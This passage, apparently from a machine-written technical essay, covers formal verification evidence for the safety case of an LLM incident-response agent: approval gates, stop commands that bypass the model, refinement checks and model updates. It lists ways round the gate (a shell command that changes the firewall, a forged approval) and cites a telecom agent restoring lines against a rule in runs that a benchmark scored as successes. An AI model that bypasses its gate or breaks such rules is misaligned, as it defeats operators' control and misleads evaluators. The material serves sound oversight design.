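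*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work. An engineer writes each requirement in a restricted form of English, and software turns it into a check for FDR, the probabilistic checker PRISM or the theorem prover Isabelle. The result, pass or fail, goes into the safety case next to the claim it concerns. If the robot's design changes, a new run replaces the old evidence. Having several tools helped with an underwater vehicle. FDR can't handle the real numbers in the vehicle's model, so Isabelle proved the model free of deadlock instead.

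*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) notes that there are few successful examples of such evidence in safety-critical practice, and that human auditors have to understand and accept it. Its verifier can present a proof as a chain from the requirement down to individual queries for an automatic solver, but work remains to make that chain convincing to auditors. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), engineers at Bosch disagreed about formal verification. Every participant with less than a year of safety experience answered that it would definitely make systems safer, while another participant concluded that in most cases it was not ready for production.

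### Wrong model, wrong property, unsound tool

*The model may be wrong.* *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) credits Cohn with observing that verification relates two mathematical models, one of a chip and one of what its designers intended. The proof doesn't cover the chip itself or the designers' actual intentions. *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026) reports that 18.8% of a small group of users were only slightly confident that their model matched the real protocol. The main causes were the lack of a method for validating a model and of ways to compare it with the implementation.

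Every engineering model is false in some respects. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, ask whether each simplification is "true enough" for the decision at hand. A simplification can pass this test for one claim and fail it for another. For example, treating isolation as a single instant does not affect the approval claim, as long as the approval comes before the call starts. It does affect the stop claim, because an isolation already under way may continue after the agent halts. A safety case should therefore defend each simplification for each claim that uses it. Recordings of the real agent can provide some of the evidence.

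*The property may be wrong.* Yan and colleagues require, for example, that a robot drop a flag when it detects a dangerous gas. After the signal for a detection, their specification allows only further signals until the flag drops, and they check this in the traces model. A robot that detected the gas and then froze would pass. The result supports "the robot does nothing else before it drops the flag", which is weaker than the English requirement. Yet the software would record the English requirement as satisfied.

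A smaller error in a specification would be just as hard to notice. In the specification printed for a painting robot, the process gives its first response and then continues as the specification of a different requirement, whereas in the general template it would return to its own start. This may be only a misprint, but a reader of the safety case would see the same "true" whether or not the version that was checked contained the error.

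The avionics industry's guidance on formal methods, which Foster and colleagues quote, leaves this problem to human review. Besides reading the specification, reviewers can run the check on agents that should fail it. If HASTY, which isolates a machine without waiting for an answer, passed the approval check, the specification would be wrong.

*The tool may be unsound.* *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) considers a prover that accepts false results more worrying than one that misses true ones. It concludes that people should treat the results of such tools with care and perhaps confirm them by another mechanism, not that they should give up the tools. Confirming results with a second tool is practical for the alert agent, since FDR and ProB read the same CSP models. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* warns about combining several logics without a clear account of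 how they fit together. A safety case for the alert agent may use two CSP models and two temporal logics, so whoever writes it has to make sure that "isolate" means the same thing in all of them.

Even if all three replies succeed, some doubt remains. Safety cases usually make yes-or-no claims, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that a decision-maker still has to ask how confident anyone is that a claim is true. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, gives a way to answer for ordinary software. If p is the probability that the software contains no fault, then:

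P(failure on one demand) = P(failure on one demand, if faulty) × (1 − p)

Suppose the company is 99% sure that the gate's code is free of faults, and that a faulty gate would let through one unapproved isolation in a thousand attempts. The chance that any one attempt succeeds is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. A proof is valuable because it raises the company's confidence that the code is free of faults, even if that confidence stays below 100%. This calculation suits the gate better than the language model, because "free of faults" has no clear meaning for a language model.

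(Whether the argument itself should also be written in formal logic is a separate question. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey, found researchers divided on whether that increases confidence.)

### Four claims about the alert agent

The fragment below is for a design in which ordinary code places the gate in front of every tool and accepts stop commands directly from the operator. The code also includes the counter and timeout from the previous section, but the counter now starts at each alert and also counts blocked proposals, and the timeout also applies if the incident team stops responding. The finite model represents the language model with the unconstrained CHOOSER.

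The top claim is that this agent is acceptably safe to isolate office computers while an incident team is on duty. The argument addresses four hazards: the agent cuts off a machine without permission, nobody can stop it, it forgets an incident, or it becomes unable to respond. The last column lists defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) defines these as factors, conditions or events that weaken or invalidate a claim. In its example, the claim is that a drone can "safely fly in current wind conditions", and the defeater is that the wind may be different higher up.

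| Claim the result supports | Evidence | Assumptions to argue separately | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate runs the isolation tool only after an approval, and each approval allows one isolation. | trace check against LOCKED | Every way of cutting off a machine goes through the gate. Only the incident team can send an approval. | a shell command that changes the firewall; a forged approval |
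| Whenever the agent has settled, it accepts a stop command, and hidden activity can't keep it from settling. | failures-divergences check against READY | The command reaches the code without going through the language model. Every tool call returns. | a tool call that hangs; a lost connection to the operator |
| Once a ticket is open, the agent resolves or escalates the incident within n events, unless someone stops it. | deadline check in the stable failures model, after a check for divergence | The counter and the timeout work as modelled. The escalation tool works. | an outage of the ticket service; a limit that exists only in the model |
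| After every alert, the design still allows some course of events that leads to isolation. | CTL check | The language model and the team would take that course when it is needed. | a language model that always escalates; an expired password for the isolation tool |

#### Approvals and tickets without names

The first claim is worded "an approval" rather than "approval of that isolation" because the events in LOCKED don't name a machine. The team might approve isolating a laptop, and the language model could then isolate the payroll server. To support the stronger claim, the modeller has to write approve.m and isolate.m for each machine m and change the gate in the same way. A two-state specification for a single machine is then enough, and FDR can repeat the check for each of the others.

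Tickets have the same problem. If the language model opens two tickets for one alert, a single resolve event satisfies the deadline for both. The language model can also resolve an incident without investigating it, so the third claim covers closing tickets but does not cover how well the agent dealt with the intrusion.

#### Records and facts

A gate can act only on what it can observe. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) illustrates this with a telephone company's agent, which must not restore a line after a record has shown that the line's contract has ended. Such a record appeared in 32 of 456 recorded runs, and the agent restored the line anyway in 30 of those 32. The benchmark's scoring counted 22 of those 30 runs as successes.

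If a gate blocks such calls, the rule holds in every run of the gated system, provided that all calls go through the gate and it remembers the record. The original system still violates the rule, so the safety case has to state which system the claim covers. There is no evidence that either system satisfies the rule "never restore a line whose contract has actually ended", because a record can be out of date. Similarly, the alert agent's gate could require a record that a machine is compromised, but it could not ensure that the machine actually is compromised.

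#### Hidden proposals

To check the second claim, the modeller hides searches and blocked proposals, which never affect the network. The counter matters here as well as for the tickets. Without it, the hidden events could go on forever and the check against READY would fail. To claim that the agent also halts, the company must use OBEYS as the specification.

#### Closing tickets without a counter

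Without the counter and the timeout, the company would have to use LTL and put more assumptions into the claim: "If the scheduler keeps running the agent, and the language model eventually proposes to close each ticket, every ticket is closed." With an unconstrained language model, the second condition almost repeats the conclusion. The deadline claim is better for the present design because it needs no condition on what the language model proposes.

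#### From possible to likely

The fourth result shows only that isolation is possible. To claim that the agent will respond to real intrusions, the company needs tests.

Huang shows how far such a test result reaches. The telecom agent followed one rule in all 456 runs, which covered 114 tasks with four attempts at each. Attempts at the same task are not independent, so Huang counts 114 independent trials. The upper limit on the violation rate, with 95% confidence, is then:

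1 − 0.05^(1/114) ≈ 2.6%

Treating all 456 runs as independent would give 0.66%, which is too optimistic. Likewise, if the alert agent isolated the right machine in all 114 independent test intrusions, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the agent would fail in at most 2.6% of intrusions drawn from the same source. Real attackers choose their own intrusions, so the safety case also needs an argument that the test intrusions resemble real ones.

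### What a change does to the claims

Many companies don't control the language model they use. Lee and colleagues note that the supplier may update the model without notice, so nobody can freeze the configuration that the safety case describes. Barrett and colleagues add that customers would benefit from a safety case for the language model itself, which they could build into their own, but that AI developers don't currently provide one.

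Huang treats a new model, prompt or set of tools as a new deployment and does not carry evidence over from the old one without a further argument. This is the right rule for test results. For a claim proved with CHOOSER, the further argument is short because the proof already covers every sequence of proposals, including the new language model's, as long as the gate, the tools and the permissions stay the same.

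| Change | Approval | Stop | Ticket deadline | Isolation possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New language model or prompt | holds | holds | holds | holds for the design, but the tests need repeating |
| Component replaced by a refinement of it | holds | holds for failures-divergences refinement | holds for failures-divergences refinement | may fail |
| New tool | check again and look for new routes to isolation | check again | check again | check again and repeat the tests |

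The third entry in the first row depends on the counter. If the company had instead supported closure with evidence that the old language model always stopped searching, the upgrade would remove that support, because the new model might search for longer even if it were better in every other way.

Refinement saves work when a component changes. Suppose the part of the agent that gathers evidence may search up to three times, and a new version always searches exactly once. FDR can compare the two versions without the rest of the agent. If the new version refines the old one in the failures-divergences model, the agent with the new version also refines the old agent, and the first three claims still hold.

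Trace refinement alone would support only the approval claim, because it accepts a component that crashes after opening a ticket. The possibility claim can fail under any kind of refinement, as the OPTION and TIMID example showed.

Developers who use FDR's priority operator to put stop commands first should check the whole system again after a change, because priority doesn't preserve trace refinement. Suppose a developer replaces an agent that offers both search and stop with one that only searches. The replacement is a trace refinement of the original. But if stop has priority, the original can't search while stop is available, whereas the replacement can search forever. Closure claims that depend on fairness also survive refinement only in the refusal traces model and with a suitable definition of fairness.

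A defeater may also appear long after deployment. For each one, Gohar and colleagues recommend recording the version in which someone found it, the assumptions behind it, the part of the system it affects, the risk that remains after any remedy, and the events that should prompt a review. For the approval claim, those events would include any new tool or permission and any change to how approvals reach the gate.

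### Refinement or formulas

The main argument for writing specifications as processes is that developers can build and replace an agent part by part, as in the evidence-gathering example. A team that expects to change its components often will benefit most. A process can also be run one event at a time, so a reviewer who doubts that LOCKED is right can try a sequence of events and see whether LOCKED allows it.

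A reviewer may never have seen CSP. The closure rule is short enough to read aloud as the temporal-logic formula G(ticket ⇒ F(resolve ∨ escalate)), but not as a CSP process. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that defining one of their specifications takes considerable expertise in CSP, and their restricted English is meant to spare engineers from learning it. But in the gas detector example, the English obscured the fact that the check allowed the robot to freeze.

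Reviewers can misread formulas too. Few people would notice the difference between a strong and a weak "until", or that a formula with "next" may hold when nothing more happens. I haven't seen an experiment comparing how often reviewers misread the two notations, so the belief that formulas are easier to read rests mainly on experience.

For prohibitions, developers can combine temporal logic with trace checks. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts a graph of an agent's workflow from any of four common programming frameworks. The developer writes rules in a language that covers the safety properties of LTL, and the tool turns each rule into the kind of automaton a trace check uses. The reviewer can then read the formula while the checker works with the automaton. The tool took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, and missing human approval steps were common among the 18 workflows tested.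 Refinement has a clearer advantage for the stop claim, because standard temporal logics can't express it.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

The word "passed" is the least informative part of a result. A reviewer of the alert agent's safety case should ask for:

- **The specification and the kind of check.** Both should stand next to the English claim. "Traces" beside a claim that something will happen is a reason to reject the evidence.
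- **The list of events.** For each event, the developers should point to the code that produces it, and recordings made from outside the agent should show no action that the list omits.
- **Agents that fail.** HASTY should fail the approval check, SELECTIVE the stop check, a plan that leaves its ticket open the deadline check, and TIMID the possibility check.
- **An agent that works.** Since an agent that does nothing passes every prohibition, the developers should show that theirs can handle an alert from start to finish.
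- **Every condition in a claim.** Fairness, answers from the team and working tools each need their own evidence and someone responsible for keeping them true.
- **Versions.** The case should identify the language model, prompt, tools, permissions and gate it covers, and say which changes require a new check.
- **Known defeaters.** The list should include those that the developers have not resolved, with the remaining risk.

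The reviewer should also talk to the people who will approve the deployment. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI-written safety cases may look coherent even though nobody understands them, and they propose testing whether decision-makers can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise what the case contains. They haven't yet tried this on real decision-makers. For the alert agent, the reviewer could ask what FDR would report if the gate no longer withdrew an approval after an isolation. Someone who understands the first claim should be able to describe the counterexample, in which one approval is followed by two isolations.
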